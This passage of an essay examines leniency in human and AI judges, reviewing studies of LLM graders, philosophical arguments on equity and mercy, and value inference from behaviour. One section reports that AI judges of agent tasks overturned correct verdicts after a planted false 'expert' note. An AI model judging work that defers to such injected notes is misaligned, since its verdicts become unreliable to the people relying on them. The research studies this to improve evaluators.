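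Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026), in *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, tried a language-model grader in a first-year engineering course in Australia. The system runs tests on a student's code and has a language model assess the work against each item of the marking scheme. Tutors gave 184 submissions an average of 80.5 out of 100, while the system gave 79 of them an average of 60.0. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the system may lack the tutors' leniency in borderline cases.

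The correlation between the system's scores and the tutors' was −0.18, which is not significantly different from zero, and with 79 submissions a true correlation much above zero is unlikely. If the system had only removed leniency, both sets of scores should still have ranked students in roughly the same order, as they would if a marker took 20 points off everyone. The tutors' scores were bunched near the top, which would weaken any correlation, but the system and the tutors seem to have been measuring largely different things.

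Qiu and colleagues also point out that both sets of scores have a similar distribution, with most marks fairly high and a tail of low ones. They take this as a sign that the tutors and the system recognise similar differences in quality. But shuffling the tutors' marks among the students at random would leave the distribution unchanged. Some of the system's low marks may also result from faults. One sample of its feedback describes the student's code as missing, although the comparison was supposed to include only complete submissions.

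Other language-model graders have been too generous. In an early study, *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models mark trivia answers against a key. They assumed that a model judges some answers properly and marks the rest "correct" at a fixed rate, whatever the answer. By their estimates, GPT-4 Turbo judged 87 answers in 100 properly and marked about nine of the other 13 "correct". Most of the models they tested also tended to mark answers "correct" when they did not judge them properly.

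Results were more mixed on a much harder test. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had five AI models write proofs for 272 university-level mathematics problems. Experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs and passed 67.7% of them. Seven language models marked the same proofs. The reported pass rates and error rates imply the following results for every 1,000 proofs.

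| Marker | Proofs passed | Passed, though experts failed them | Failed, though experts passed them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 677 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 722 | 128 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 741 | 123 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 902 | 242 | 17 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts', partly because the proofs it wrongly passed and those it wrongly failed offset each other. Its grades differed from the experts' on 211 proofs in 1,000, compared with 182 for GPT-5.2 Pro, so choosing between the two by pass rate alone would mean choosing the less accurate one.

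How generously a model graded also depended on the subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs an average of 0.36 higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts let complex analysis proofs skip standard steps, while the models penalised the omission.

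The quality of the AI-written proofs may also explain the difference between subjects. The proofs were often wrong in combinatorics and mostly right in complex analysis. A marker who applies the same standards to both subjects but makes mistakes will overrate proofs more often where most are bad and underrate them more often where most are good.

Formatting also seems to have mattered. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to grade a proof slightly more generously when it contained more mathematical typesetting. This is closer to situational leniency, because the marking scheme gives no credit for typesetting.

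### Telling a judge what is at stake

A language-model grader may also respond to circumstances unrelated to the work. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 1,520 AI-written answers safe or unsafe. They then repeated the test with a short notice added to the instructions. One notice said that models with low scores would have to be retrained, another that they would be permanently withdrawn, and a third that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

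The judges became slightly more lenient on average. In the two sets of answers designed to test safety, the share they labelled unsafe fell by about three percentage points with each notice. The effect was largest for subtly harmful answers. In one set, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33% of these answers unsafe without a notice and 23% when told that high scores would lead to release.

Mercy towards the model being graded doesn't explain this pattern well, since the threat of permanent withdrawal had no more effect than the promise of release. A sensible weighing of the harm from each kind of error doesn't explain it well either. By the threshold formula, judges should demand stronger evidence for a finding of "unsafe" when they learn that a mistake will shut down a good model. They should become stricter when they learn that a wrong finding of "safe" will expose millions of people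 to a bad model, but these judges became more lenient.

Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons showed no shift towards strictness, but their detailed results show 56, including ten with no change at all.

| Set of answers | More lenient | Unchanged | Stricter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| Both | 46 | 10 | 16 |

Most of the evidence for leniency therefore comes from one set of answers. The 72 comparisons aren't independent either, because each judge's verdicts without a notice serve as the baseline for three of them. If a judge was harsh by chance in that first round, all three comparisons would look lenient. Gupta and colleagues also didn't test a neutral notice of similar length, so the judges may have reacted as they would to any official-sounding announcement, rather than to the consequences this one described.

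One of the three models writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these texts for signs that the model had considered the consequences, and found none. If that is right, reading a model's reasoning won't reveal this kind of leniency, just as the federal judges' opinions never mentioned the general's character. But the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which should turn up occasionally in any long discussion of harmful answers, so a count of zero raises some doubt about whether the search worked.

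### Telling a judge what to expect

Graders that can check the work themselves are still easy to sway. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges of whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and open files. The researchers added a false note in which an expert reviewer was confident that the agent had failed, or that it had succeeded. The table shows how often the note overturned a verdict that the judge had got right without it.

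| Type of task | Pass changed to fail by a note of failure | Fail changed to pass by a note of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Organising files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command-line work | 28% | 5% |
| Fixing software bugs | 21% | 36% |

Notes of failure did more damage in four of the five types of task, all but software bugs. Brown and colleagues suggest that the software problems may have been in the judges' training data, or that it is hard to persuade a judge to disregard a test that the software has visibly passed.

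The note of success was easier to refute than the note of failure. It claimed that the agent had met all the requirements, so a single unmet requirement was enough to show that it was false. The note of failure claimed only that "some" requirements were unmet, and a judge that has checked everything it can think of may still have missed something the expert noticed. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from the wording rather than from a general tendency towards severity.

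Giving some weight to an expert's opinion is also reasonable. Without a note, the judges were right only 71% to 76% of the time, and they had no way of knowing that the expert was invented. In one case, though, a judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records into a database as instructed and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the agent because the expert had said it failed. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the model similarly investigated about as thoroughly as before and reached the right conclusion, then abandoned it.

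A warning to ignore earlier reviews preserved more correct verdicts, but also more wrong ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts without the warning and 5% with it. It corrected 30% of wrong verdicts without the warning and 12% with it.

Machines that judge therefore have situational leniency of their own, and sometimes severity. Ofqual's officials adopted the small-class rule on purpose and could defend it, but nobody decided that a proof should score higher for its typesetting, or that an answer should pass more easily because the model that wrote it might be released. Developers can look for such effects more easily than a school can, because they can give a model the same script twice and change only the circumstance, whereas a teacher would remember the first reading.

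## Arguments for leniency and for equal treatment

Finding that a judge or a model is more lenient in some circumstances doesn't settle whether it should be. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this since antiquity, mostly about punishment, and they distinguish equity from mercy. Equity means correcting a general rule where applying it to a particular case would defeat the rule's purpose. Mercy means treating someone less harshly than justice would permit, out of concern for that person.

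For example, a woman steps onto a train to help a passenger who has collapsed, and the doors close behind her. She has no ticket, so under the rule she owes a penalty fare. An inspector who lets her off is applying equity, because the rule exists to stop people travelling free and she wasn't trying to travel. A man in the next carriage lost his job that morning and decided to save money by not buying a ticket. Letting him off would be mercy, because he did what the rule exists to stop.

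### Correcting a rule where it fails

The classic defence of equity is in Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. Legislators write a rule that suits most cases, knowing that it will sometimes go wrong. Aristotle blames neither them nor the law, because human affairs are so varied. When an unforeseen case arises, the judge should decide as the legislator would have done "had he been present". Aristotle compares such a decision to the lead rulers that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

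Equity in this sense is a better kind of justice, and it need not be lenient. Ransome (2008), in *Above the Sceptred Sway*, points out that Aristotle wanted judges to correct a rule whether it was too harsh or too lenient. If the railway exempted people who board to help in an emergency from the fare, and a man asked a friend to pretend to faint so that he could ride free, an equitable judge would make him pay.

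Kull (2022) describes this power to correct rules as the most characteristic function of traditional equity in the courts. American judges had to use similar discretion during the Covid-19 pandemic, when prisoners' requests for compassionate release raised questions that the law had not settled. Weber (2025), in *Grappling with Judicial Discretion in Complex Times*, sees a benefit in this discretion because it let judges consider possible harm to the prisoners and their communities.

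The danger is that judges will attribute their own opinions to the legislator. *Grounding Equitable Powers* (2025) treats equity as the study of a law's implicit exceptions and links it to concerns about judges' power and accountability. Making judges state each exception in terms that cover similar future cases is a partial safeguard. The inspector can do this easily ("people who board to help in an emergency don't owe a fare"), and the railway can then reject the exception if it disagrees.

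### Attention to a particular life

Seneca wrote *De Clementia* ("On Mercy") as advice to the emperor Nero. He tells a ruler to be slow to believe accusations, to search out the truth and to befriend innocence, but he says this is a matter of "justice, not mercy" (quoted in translation in Merlin CCC, 2023). For Seneca, a ruler shows mercy when he knows that someone deserves punishment and stops short of the penalty he could justly impose. Barrozo (2007), in *Punishing Cruelly*, credits Seneca with the first account of cruelty in punishment that focuses on the person who punishes.

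In her essay *Equity and Mercy*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum links equity to mercy. The Greek word for equity, *epieikeia*, also suggested mildness, and she thinks the two belong together. In a passage that Ransome quotes, she describes judging "with sensitivity to all the particulars of a person and situation" while being inclined to punish leniently.

Looking closely at a person helps a judge be accurate, but it supports leniency only when the details are mitigating. A rule describes an act, and the pressures that led to it often come out only when someone asks. An inspector who had talked to the man who lost his job would find him less blameworthy than one who had only checked his ticket. But the conversation might also reveal that the man had dodged fares for years and found it funny.

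### Rules written for imperfect enforcement

Lawmakers build some leniency into a law when they expect the police to miss most offences. Suppose a town sets a £100 fine for speeding when the police catch one speeding trip in 200. A commuter who drives slightly too fast on 400 trips a year can expect two fines, or £200. If cameras caught every trip, she would owe £40,000 for the same driving. The town would have to cut the fine to 50p to keep her yearly cost the same.

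Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that inefficiency protects people from the perfect enforcement of laws. Machines can now detect some offences, identify the offender and impose the penalty without human involvement. Hartzog and colleagues propose that anyone who automates one of these stages should preserve or increase the inefficiency of the others.

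In an experiment summarised on the technology news site Slashdot, programmers had to turn speeding law into software. A driver who habitually goes 5 mph over the limit may break the law dozens of times in an hour of city driving, but a police officer would be unlikely to give her more than one ticket. The written law did not settle whether each speed reading was a separate offence or a run of readings counted as one, so the programmers had to choose. Legislators had little reason to settle this when officers wrote every ticket by hand.

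Some systems still include human review. Nott's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* describes cameras from the company Acusensus that detect drivers using phones or not wearing seat belts, and send likely offences to human reviewers without identifying the driver. Anonymity prevents the reviewers from favouring their friends, but it probably also prevents them from learning that a driver was rushing a child to hospital.

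One objection is that legislators should reduce any penalty that is too harsh for perfect enforcement. Everyone who speeds would then pay a small fine, whereas inefficient enforcement imposes large fines on a few drivers, who may be the ones the police already watch most. This is the better solution if legislators act in time, but Hartzog and colleagues have a stronger case if speed cameras arrive years before the new penalties.

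Their argument is also stronger for speeding than for murder. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) warns that tools such as DNA matching and facial recognition endanger society because they detect crime too well. That fear is reasonable where the criminal law covers things most people do, but nobody set the sentence for murder on the assumption that most murderers should escape. Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024) expect automation to increase traffic enforcement dramatically, and they propose principles for "ideal" rather than perfect enforcement.

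### The case against merciful officials

The main argument against leniency is that like cases should be treated alike. If the inspector lets off the man who lost his job, a woman in the same carriage who also lost hers, but was too embarrassed to mention it, still has to pay.

Ransome sets out a related objection to mercy in the criminal courts. A guilty person deserves a certain severity of punishment, and a judge who imposes less is unjust. Being merciful means imposing less than the person deserves without any obligation to do so, so a merciful judge is unjust. If there was a good reason for the lighter sentence, the offender deserved it, and imposing it was ordinary justice.

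The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy made a similar argument in the 1980s, which applies more to officials than to private people. Unlike a lender, who gives up her own money when she forgives a debt, a judge who forgives a crime gives up something that belongs to the public.

Dan Markel, a law professor, developed the argument from equality in his 2004 article *Against Mercy*. According to Hessick's *Equality and Justice* (2026), Markel started from the principle that everyone is entitled to the same liberties under the law. An official who is lenient with some offenders and not others therefore needs a reason. Markel accepted leniency as equity if the reason concerned the offender's choice to commit the crime or the seriousness of the crime. He objected to leniency for any other reason.

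One reply is that a crime may deserve a range of penalties, so a judge can choose the lightest and still be just. Ransome, who attributes this idea to H. Scott Hestevold, rejects it, arguing that each crime deserves a single severity of punishment. That seems too precise, since it is hard to believe a burglary deserves exactly 31 months in prison and not 30. Hestevold's idea makes room for some mercy, but it doesn't answer Markel, because a burglar who gets the heaviest penalty in the range can still ask why someone just like him got the lightest.

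The philosopher Alwynne Smart argued that mercy is right only when a judge's other obligations require it, for example to avoid harming innocent people such as an offender's children. Claudia Card replied that leniency a judge is obliged to show can't be mercy. She may be right about the word, but the children's need for their father is still a reason to reduce his sentence.

What equality requires is also open to dispute. Bowers (2020) discusses scholars who distinguish equal results from an equal opportunity to argue for leniency, and who would accept even a lottery as fair. On this view, the inspector treats passengers equally if he asks each of them whether there is anything he should know. But some people are much better than others at explaining themselves, and some can pay a lawyer to do it for them.

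### Scatter and favouritism

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue in *Noise* that inconsistent sentencing is unfair even if harsh and lenient sentences balance out. A man who serves five years too many is not helped when someone else serves five years too few. Heller quotes their account of Marvin Frankel in *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*. Frankel was an American judge who called on Congress in the 1970s to bind judges with impersonal rules. In one of the examples he collected, two men with no criminal record had each cashed a forged cheque for less than $60, and one was sentenced to 15 years and the other to 30 days.

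Congress responded in 1984 with a law that led to detailed sentencing guidelines. Kahneman and colleagues write that the guidelines reduced both noise and bias, and that racial disparities grew again after the guidelines became advisory.

Hessick replies that making sentences more uniform makes them less proportionate. A guideline can account for guns and the amount stolen, but it will always leave out something that matters. Stephen Breyer, a main drafter of the American guidelines, admitted that the number of possibly relevant distinctions "is endless".

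Whether guidelines or judges do better depends partly on how much the guidelines leave out and how much judges' sentences vary at random. Suppose half the people convicted of an offence deserve 12 months and half deserve 24, for reasons the guideline doesn't mention. The guideline sets 18 months for everyone. Judges can tell the two groups apart, but each sentence they give is too high or too low, at random, by a fixed amount.

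| Who decides | Sentence if 12 months is deserved | Sentence if 24 months is deserved | Error in each case | Gap between identical offenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guideline | 18 | 18 | 6 months | None |
| Judges who scatter by 4 months | 8 or 16 | 20 or 28 | 4 months | Up to 8 months |
| Judges who scatter by 8 months | 4 or 20 | 16 or 32 | 8 months | Up to 16 months |

The guideline is clearly better than judges whose sentences vary by eight months. If they vary by four months, the judges come closer than the guideline to what each offender deserves, but they treat identical offenders differently. In that case, someone who cares most about proportion should prefer the judges, and someone who cares most about equality should prefer the guideline.

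A commission can also improve the guideline by adding the missing distinction, and appeal courts can constrain the judges. Markel complained that American judges with full discretion didn't have to explain their sentences and faced no meaningful review. Hessick agrees on both points, and says other countries have reduced the variation between judges by letting appeal courts decide which factors should count.

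The objection that leniency adds noise to sentencing is weak when every judge is lenient in the same way. If all judges cut sentences by two months for genuine remorse, and agreed on which offenders were genuinely remorseful, those offenders would get lighter sentences without any increase in noise.

Favouritism is a more serious problem because it consistently benefits some people over others. Umpires in Korea seem to have helped famous hitters, and teachers in New York were less likely to raise scores that fell just short when the pupils were Black or Hispanic. Kieffaber writes in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* that "crafty lawyers woo impressionable judges". Leniency that depends on sympathy will tend to go to people who resemble the judge or can afford help telling their story.

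But fixed rules also favour people with money, who can pay someone to find gaps in them. Kieffaber gives the example of the villain in the film *Cape Fear*, who learns the criminal law in prison and then terrorises a man without breaking it. A judge with the power to correct the rule could stop him. Requiring judges to publish their reasons would expose some favouritism, though not the kind that judges hide from themselves.

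### Reasons about the judged and circumstances of the judge

Leniency can respond to facts about the person judged, such as why he acted or what the penalty would do to him, or it can come from the judge's own situation, such as tiredness or the fear of an embarrassing reversal. We can tell them apart by supposing that another judge takes over the case with the same information. Only the reasons that concern the person judged would still apply.

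The new judge needs the same information because a fact that only one judge knows can still be about the person judged. A teacher may know that a pupil was ill on the day of the exam. An outside marker wouldn't know this, but if she did, it would be just as good a reason for leniency.

A reason for leniency must concern the person judged and also bear on the question the judge has to answer. A defendant's birthday meets only the first condition, since it is his birthday whichever judge hears the case, but it has no bearing on his crime. Markel gave a sentence based on the defendant's name as an example of an arbitrary decision, and a shorter sentence for a birthday looks much the same.

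The two-strike count in baseball doesn't fit the distinction well. An umpire who withholds strike three because he dislikes ending a batter's turn is responding to his own discomfort. If he withholds it because few of the pitches he has to call at 0-2 are strikes, another umpire with an equally poor view would have the same reason. This reason is evidence about the pitch rather than about what the batter deserves, so we should judge it by whether it makes the calls more accurate.

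A teacher who raises a 64 to a pass at 65 may want both to protect the pupil, who could lose a diploma, and to spare herself the unpleasantness of telling him he failed. The raised mark would be the same for either reason. The risk of losing a diploma doesn't explain why she helps only pupils who came close, because a pupil who scored 50 faces the same risk. Closeness to the pass mark matters mainly because exams are imprecise, and a pupil who scored 64 is more likely than one who scored 50 to know enough to pass.

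Mercy in the strict sense fails the test almost by definition. If an offender has no claim to leniency and the judge has no duty to show it, another judge could refuse it on the same facts without doing anything wrong, so whether the offender gets mercy depends on who hears the case. This supports Murphy and Markel's view that officials shouldn't be merciful, but it doesn't count against mercy in private life, where Ransome thinks it is still admirable.

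### Whether a machine can show mercy

Kieffaber imagines a new country in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask it whether something they plan to do is legal, and the answer is binding. He argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a statute, have to welcome this system, because he thinks all their arguments come down to predictability. He doesn't claim that the system would be good.

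Kieffaber calls mercy "the ultimate unpredictability". In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean gets five years for stealing bread to feed his family. Kieffaber suggests that Valjean may have expected a judge to pity him, and might not have stolen if he had known that no judge would. This is hard to believe, because by Kieffaber's own account Valjean was nearly certain that his family would otherwise starve.

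Kieffaber's better argument is that a machine without mercy would make bad laws obvious. People could find absurd results in advance by asking the model, and would press legislators to change the law. That might help later defendants, but Valjean would still serve his five years for stealing bread. Kieffaber accepts that people would suffer before the law changed, and that judges ruling with hindsight may well make better law than legislators do.

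Designers could instead tell the machine to halve the sentence of anyone who steals food for a starving family. The machine would then be following a more detailed rule, and because Valjean would be entitled to the reduction, it wouldn't count as mercy by Ransome's definition. If the machine halved some of these sentences at random, few people would call that mercy either.

Schneier reports in *AI and Microdirectives* that some legal scholars expect computers to personalise the law and enforce it automatically. Each driver on a road might then have a different speed limit that changes with the rain. Such detailed rules would remove many of the cases in which a general rule fits badly, but only where someone had thought to measure the relevant circumstance, and Aristotle was concerned with the cases that nobody had thought of.

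Designers could instruct a language model to apply Aristotle's test to an unforeseen case by considering what the legislators would have said about it. The model wouldn't need a complete list of exceptions, which nobody could write in advance. A machine therefore seems capable of equity in principle, although GPT-4o, when prompted to consider sympathy in the war-crimes appeal, mentioned the general's good works but gave them no weight.

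Whether a model can show mercy is more doubtful, because mercy requires concern for the person. A model can give Valjean a shorter sentence and write kindly about his family, but its words don't show whether it cares about him. He gets out of prison on the same day either way, though if the model feels nothing, he would miss out on the pity of someone with power over him.

Another objection is that a model can't exercise a judge's discretion. When the law leaves a choice open, the judge hearing the case is supposed to think it through. A model trained to predict rulings makes the choice other judges usually made, and its training treats their individual choices as noise. This is a good argument against a model that only imitates past rulings. It is weaker against one that reasons about the case in front of it, and human judges also fall back on what their colleagues usually do. Cox (2026)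 adds that human judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do, and gives this as a reason to doubt explanation-based arguments against machine judges.

Simon (2026), in *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion*, thinks the losses from using robot judges would outweigh the benefits, even if they were free of improper bias and treated like cases alike. He expects that the law would stop developing from case to case and that courts would lose the practical and equitable problem-solving that helps people accept a legal system.

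People's expectations of courts may change, however. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) contrasts equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with codified justice, which puts standardisation above discretion. Re and Solow-Niederman predict that machine judges will encourage and benefit from a shift towards codified justice, because they are efficient and at least appear impartial. If so, public satisfaction with machine judges would be weak evidence that nothing of value had been lost, since people who had never seen a court make an exception might not think to ask for one.

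## Can a system tell a value from an error in human judgments?

A designer may decide that a machine should keep judges' equity and drop their favouritism. If she trains it on past decisions, she still has to distinguish the two in those decisions. She can have the machine copy the decisions, or she can try to infer what the judges wanted and where they fell short of it.

### What copying many judges removes

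A model that imitates many people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of human chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. Different players blunder in different ways, so their mistakes partly cancel when the model plays the move it rates most probable.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had found something similar in 1970, when he fitted simple formulas to the diagnoses of clinical psychologists. The formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. A formula gives the same answer to the same case every time, so it leaves out the psychologist's inconsistency.

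In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues invented a world of facts, then simulated experts who each had as few as 20% of the facts right, with random errors in the rest. A model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it picked answers in proportion to their probabilities, it did about as well as a single expert.

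The method depends on the experts making different mistakes. If they all share a misconception, the most probable answer is that misconception, and adding more experts doesn't help. Umpires seem to adjust to the count in much the same way as each other, so a model trained on 75 umpires would learn the adjustment more precisely than one trained on a single umpire.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a "reward model" to predict these preferences, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that a rater's choice may depend on whether she is tired or distressed. Usually nobody records this, so the reward model learns an average over the raters' states. If some raters are harsher than usual and others are milder, the effects cancel.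 If the work leaves most raters in the same state, the average shifts, and so do the reward model's predictions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not shown that it happens.

Imitation can also exaggerate a habit that people share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares models' preferences with people's on pairs of answers built to isolate features such as length. The models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of the comparisons. A model that learns from people who often prefer longer answers may come to prefer length for its own sake.

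### When the count is missing from the data

A model can reproduce the effect of a circumstance only if its inputs include the circumstance or something correlated with it. Suppose umpires call a pitch at the edge of the strike zone a strike 58% of the time at 3-0 and 31% of the time at 0-2, which are Green and Daniels's rates for counts with three balls and with two strikes. Three models learn from 100 such pitches at each count and then call strikes at the rates they have learned. The third model's inputs include the type of pitch. Curveballs make up 10 of the 100 pitches at 3-0 and 50 of the 100 at 0-2.

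| Who makes the calls | Strikes per 100 edge pitches at 3-0 | Strikes per 100 edge pitches at 0-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umpires | 58 | 31 |
| Model with location and count | 58 | 31 |
| Model with location only | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| Model with location and type of pitch | 47 | 42 |

Leaving out the count takes leniency away from batters at 0-2 and gives some to batters at 3-0, who had none before, so it doesn't restore the rulebook zone. If the location-only model always made the more probable call, it would call all 200 pitches balls.

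The type of pitch is a weak proxy for the count and brings back about a fifth of the gap between the counts. This model also calls a strike on 48% of fastballs at the edge and 36% of curveballs, whatever the count, although the umpires in the example ignored the type of pitch. A pitcher who throws a curveball at 3-0 is less likely to get a strike call because other pitchers throw curveballs at 0-2.

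A designer who wants to remove the effect of the count may therefore do better to include the count as an input. Once the model has learned how calls depend on it, she can set the input so that every pitch is treated as the first of the turn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a similar method for language models. The model is trained with a description of the evaluator whose feedback it is learning from, and when it goes into use, the developers replace that description with one of an ideal evaluator. Someone still has to describe the ideal evaluator, which for baseball means deciding whether an ideal umpire takes the count into account.

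### When someone records what happened next

Errors are easier to find if the data include the outcomes that the judges were trying to predict. In bail cases, courts later learn whether a released defendant came back for trial.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them fail, meaning that they miss court or commit another crime. Under a risk score with a stricter cutoff, 60 would have been released and 6 of them would have failed. The judge's failure rate is 20% and the score's is 10%, but she may think that liberty is worth more risk. The fair comparison is with the 80 defendants whom the score ranks as safest. If 16 of those would also have failed, she ranks defendants as well as the score does and differs from it only in her threshold. If only 10 would have failed, she has jailed some defendants who were safer than ones she released, and placing a higher value on liberty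 doesn't explain that.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) makes comparisons of this kind. It finds that an algorithm could prevent more failures without jailing more people, which suggests that the judges were making real errors. The main difficulty, which the paper also describes, is that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

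Inconsistency among judges can help a system tell a value from an error. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) argues that algorithms can correct a bias in the human decisions they learn from only if those decisions are noisy enough. If every judge jailed everyone who had once missed a court date, the data would never show whether such people return to court if released. A few inconsistent judges who release some of them provide that evidence. Making judges perfectly consistent would also make their shared mistakes harder to find.

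The comparison assumes that the recorded outcome is all the judge cares about. A judge who jails a man unlikely to miss his trial may be worried about the safety of the man's wife. Most of the judgments discussed so far, such as the grade on an essay, also have no later outcome to check them against.

### The same behaviour fits many sets of values

Reward inference, or working out people's values from their choices, could achieve more than imitation, because a machine that had learned what umpires are trying to do could do it better than they can. But an observer sees only an umpire's calls, which depend both on what he wants and on how well he pursues it.

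Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They call what a person would do in every possible situation his policy, π. His values are a reward function, R, which gives each action in each situation a score. A planner, p, stands for all his reasoning, good and bad, and turns values into behaviour:

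p(R) = π

An observer who knows π has to infer both the planner p and the values R. The first step of the argument is that every R is possible, because for any R there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway. Here are four explanations for why an umpire calls a smaller strike zone on an 0-2 count.

| What he values | How he turns his values into calls |
| --- | --- |
| Correct calls | Sensibly, with a blurred view of the pitch |
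| Making exactly the calls that he makes | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| Wrong calls | By doing whatever would be sensible if he wanted the reverse |

All four predict every call he will make. Watching more games wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the umpire would do in any situation.

The second step shows that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out. Any correct explanation contains enough information to work out the calls, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the calls. The second and third explanations are hardly longer than that description, because each adds only one line to it, either "he values doing this" or "he does this whatever he values". They are therefore among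 the simplest explanations.

The first explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how well the umpire sees, what he expects at each count and where he goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but don't prove it. The fourth explanation only adds two minus signs to the first, so their programs are about the same length, and program length can't even be used to distinguish an umpire who wants to be right from one who wants to be wrong. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one any explanation could have the shortest program.

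Nobody would take the last three rows seriously, because people assume that umpires mostly want something sensible and are fairly good at getting it. That assumption doesn't come from the calls. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and say that any system for inferring values must start with some. People routinely judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree, so they must also share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone.

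These assumptions are enough to rule out the absurd explanations, but they don't settle the harder question of which sensible explanation is right. Economists face the same problem, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) extends it to chatbots, where a reward learned from people's comparisons may be useful in training, but the comparisons only partly determine it.

### Three umpires who make the same calls

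Three umpires judge the location of pitches with a typical error of three inches. They call the same strike zone on the first pitch of a batter's turn. When the count is 0-2 (no balls and two strikes), each calls a strike only if the pitch looks at least 1.8 inches inside the edge of the zone.

The first umpire wants to be accurate. He knows that most close pitches at 0-2 are balls, and by the Bayesian calculation given earlier, a 1.8-inch adjustment makes him right most often. The second is kind, and doesn't call strikes on pitches that barely catch the zone because he feels sorry for a batter who is behind. The third is timid and doesn't want to end a batter's turn on a close call. A model trained on their calls would learn the same thing from each umpire.

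Now suppose that their eyesight improves.

| Umpire | Adjustment at 0-2 with a typical error of 3 inches | With an error of 1 inch | With perfect sight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 1.8 inches | 0.2 inches | None |
| Kind | 1.8 inches | 1.8 inches | 1.8 inches |
| Timid | 1.8 inches | 1.8 inches | 1.8 inches |

If all three umpires could see perfectly, only the accurate one would stop varying his calls with the count. The other two would still knowingly call some strikes balls. To tell those two apart, an observer could look at 0-1 counts, where the batter is behind but the next strike can't put him out. The kind umpire should shrink his strike zone a little there, but the timid one has no reason to.

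A fourth umpire ignores base rates and doesn't mind calling a batter out, but he thinks doing so wrongly is about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly letting the batter off. If close pitches were evenly spread around the edge of the strike zone, he too would need a pitch to look 1.8 inches inside. With an error of one inch he would need 0.6 inches, and with perfect sight he would need no margin, because he could no longer make the mistake he fears. So clearer sight also removes his adjustment, even though it came from a value. Courts demand strong proof of guilt for the same reason, and they would not need to give anyone the benefit of the doubt if they could see the past.

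Giving umpires a clearer view therefore distinguishes leniency that depends on uncertainty from leniency that doesn't. In principle, how fast the adjustment shrinks can also distinguish the first umpire, the accurate one, from the fourth, because halving the error cuts the first umpire's adjustment to a quarter and the fourth's to a half.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice calls Bob's bet, which means that she pays to see his cards. She may want his money and think her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think his hand is better because he has played confidently. These motives are opposite, but both lead her to call. An observer could normally tell which one she has by watching how she plays when she knows his cards.

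This doesn't get around the theorem, because Alice's policy already includes what she does when she knows Bob's cards. The test works only if she wants the same thing in both situations and reasons in roughly the same way. The umpire test depends on the same assumption, so it would mislead if an umpire with perfect sight started to enjoy helping the underdog.

If a researcher knows what someone wants, that person's behaviour can reveal what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis player serving. We can safely assume that he wants to win the game, so his choices show what he expects to happen. Likewise, a researcher who assumes that umpires want to be right can infer from their calls what they expect at each count.

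Kindness is harder to isolate. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that an observer can't separate what someone wants for himself from his concern for others without watching him in several groups. If an umpire who only works games between the same two teams is lenient with batters in trouble, he might feel sorry for them, or he might like the team that is usually losing. Watching him with other teams would help an observer tell which.

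### Observation and experiment

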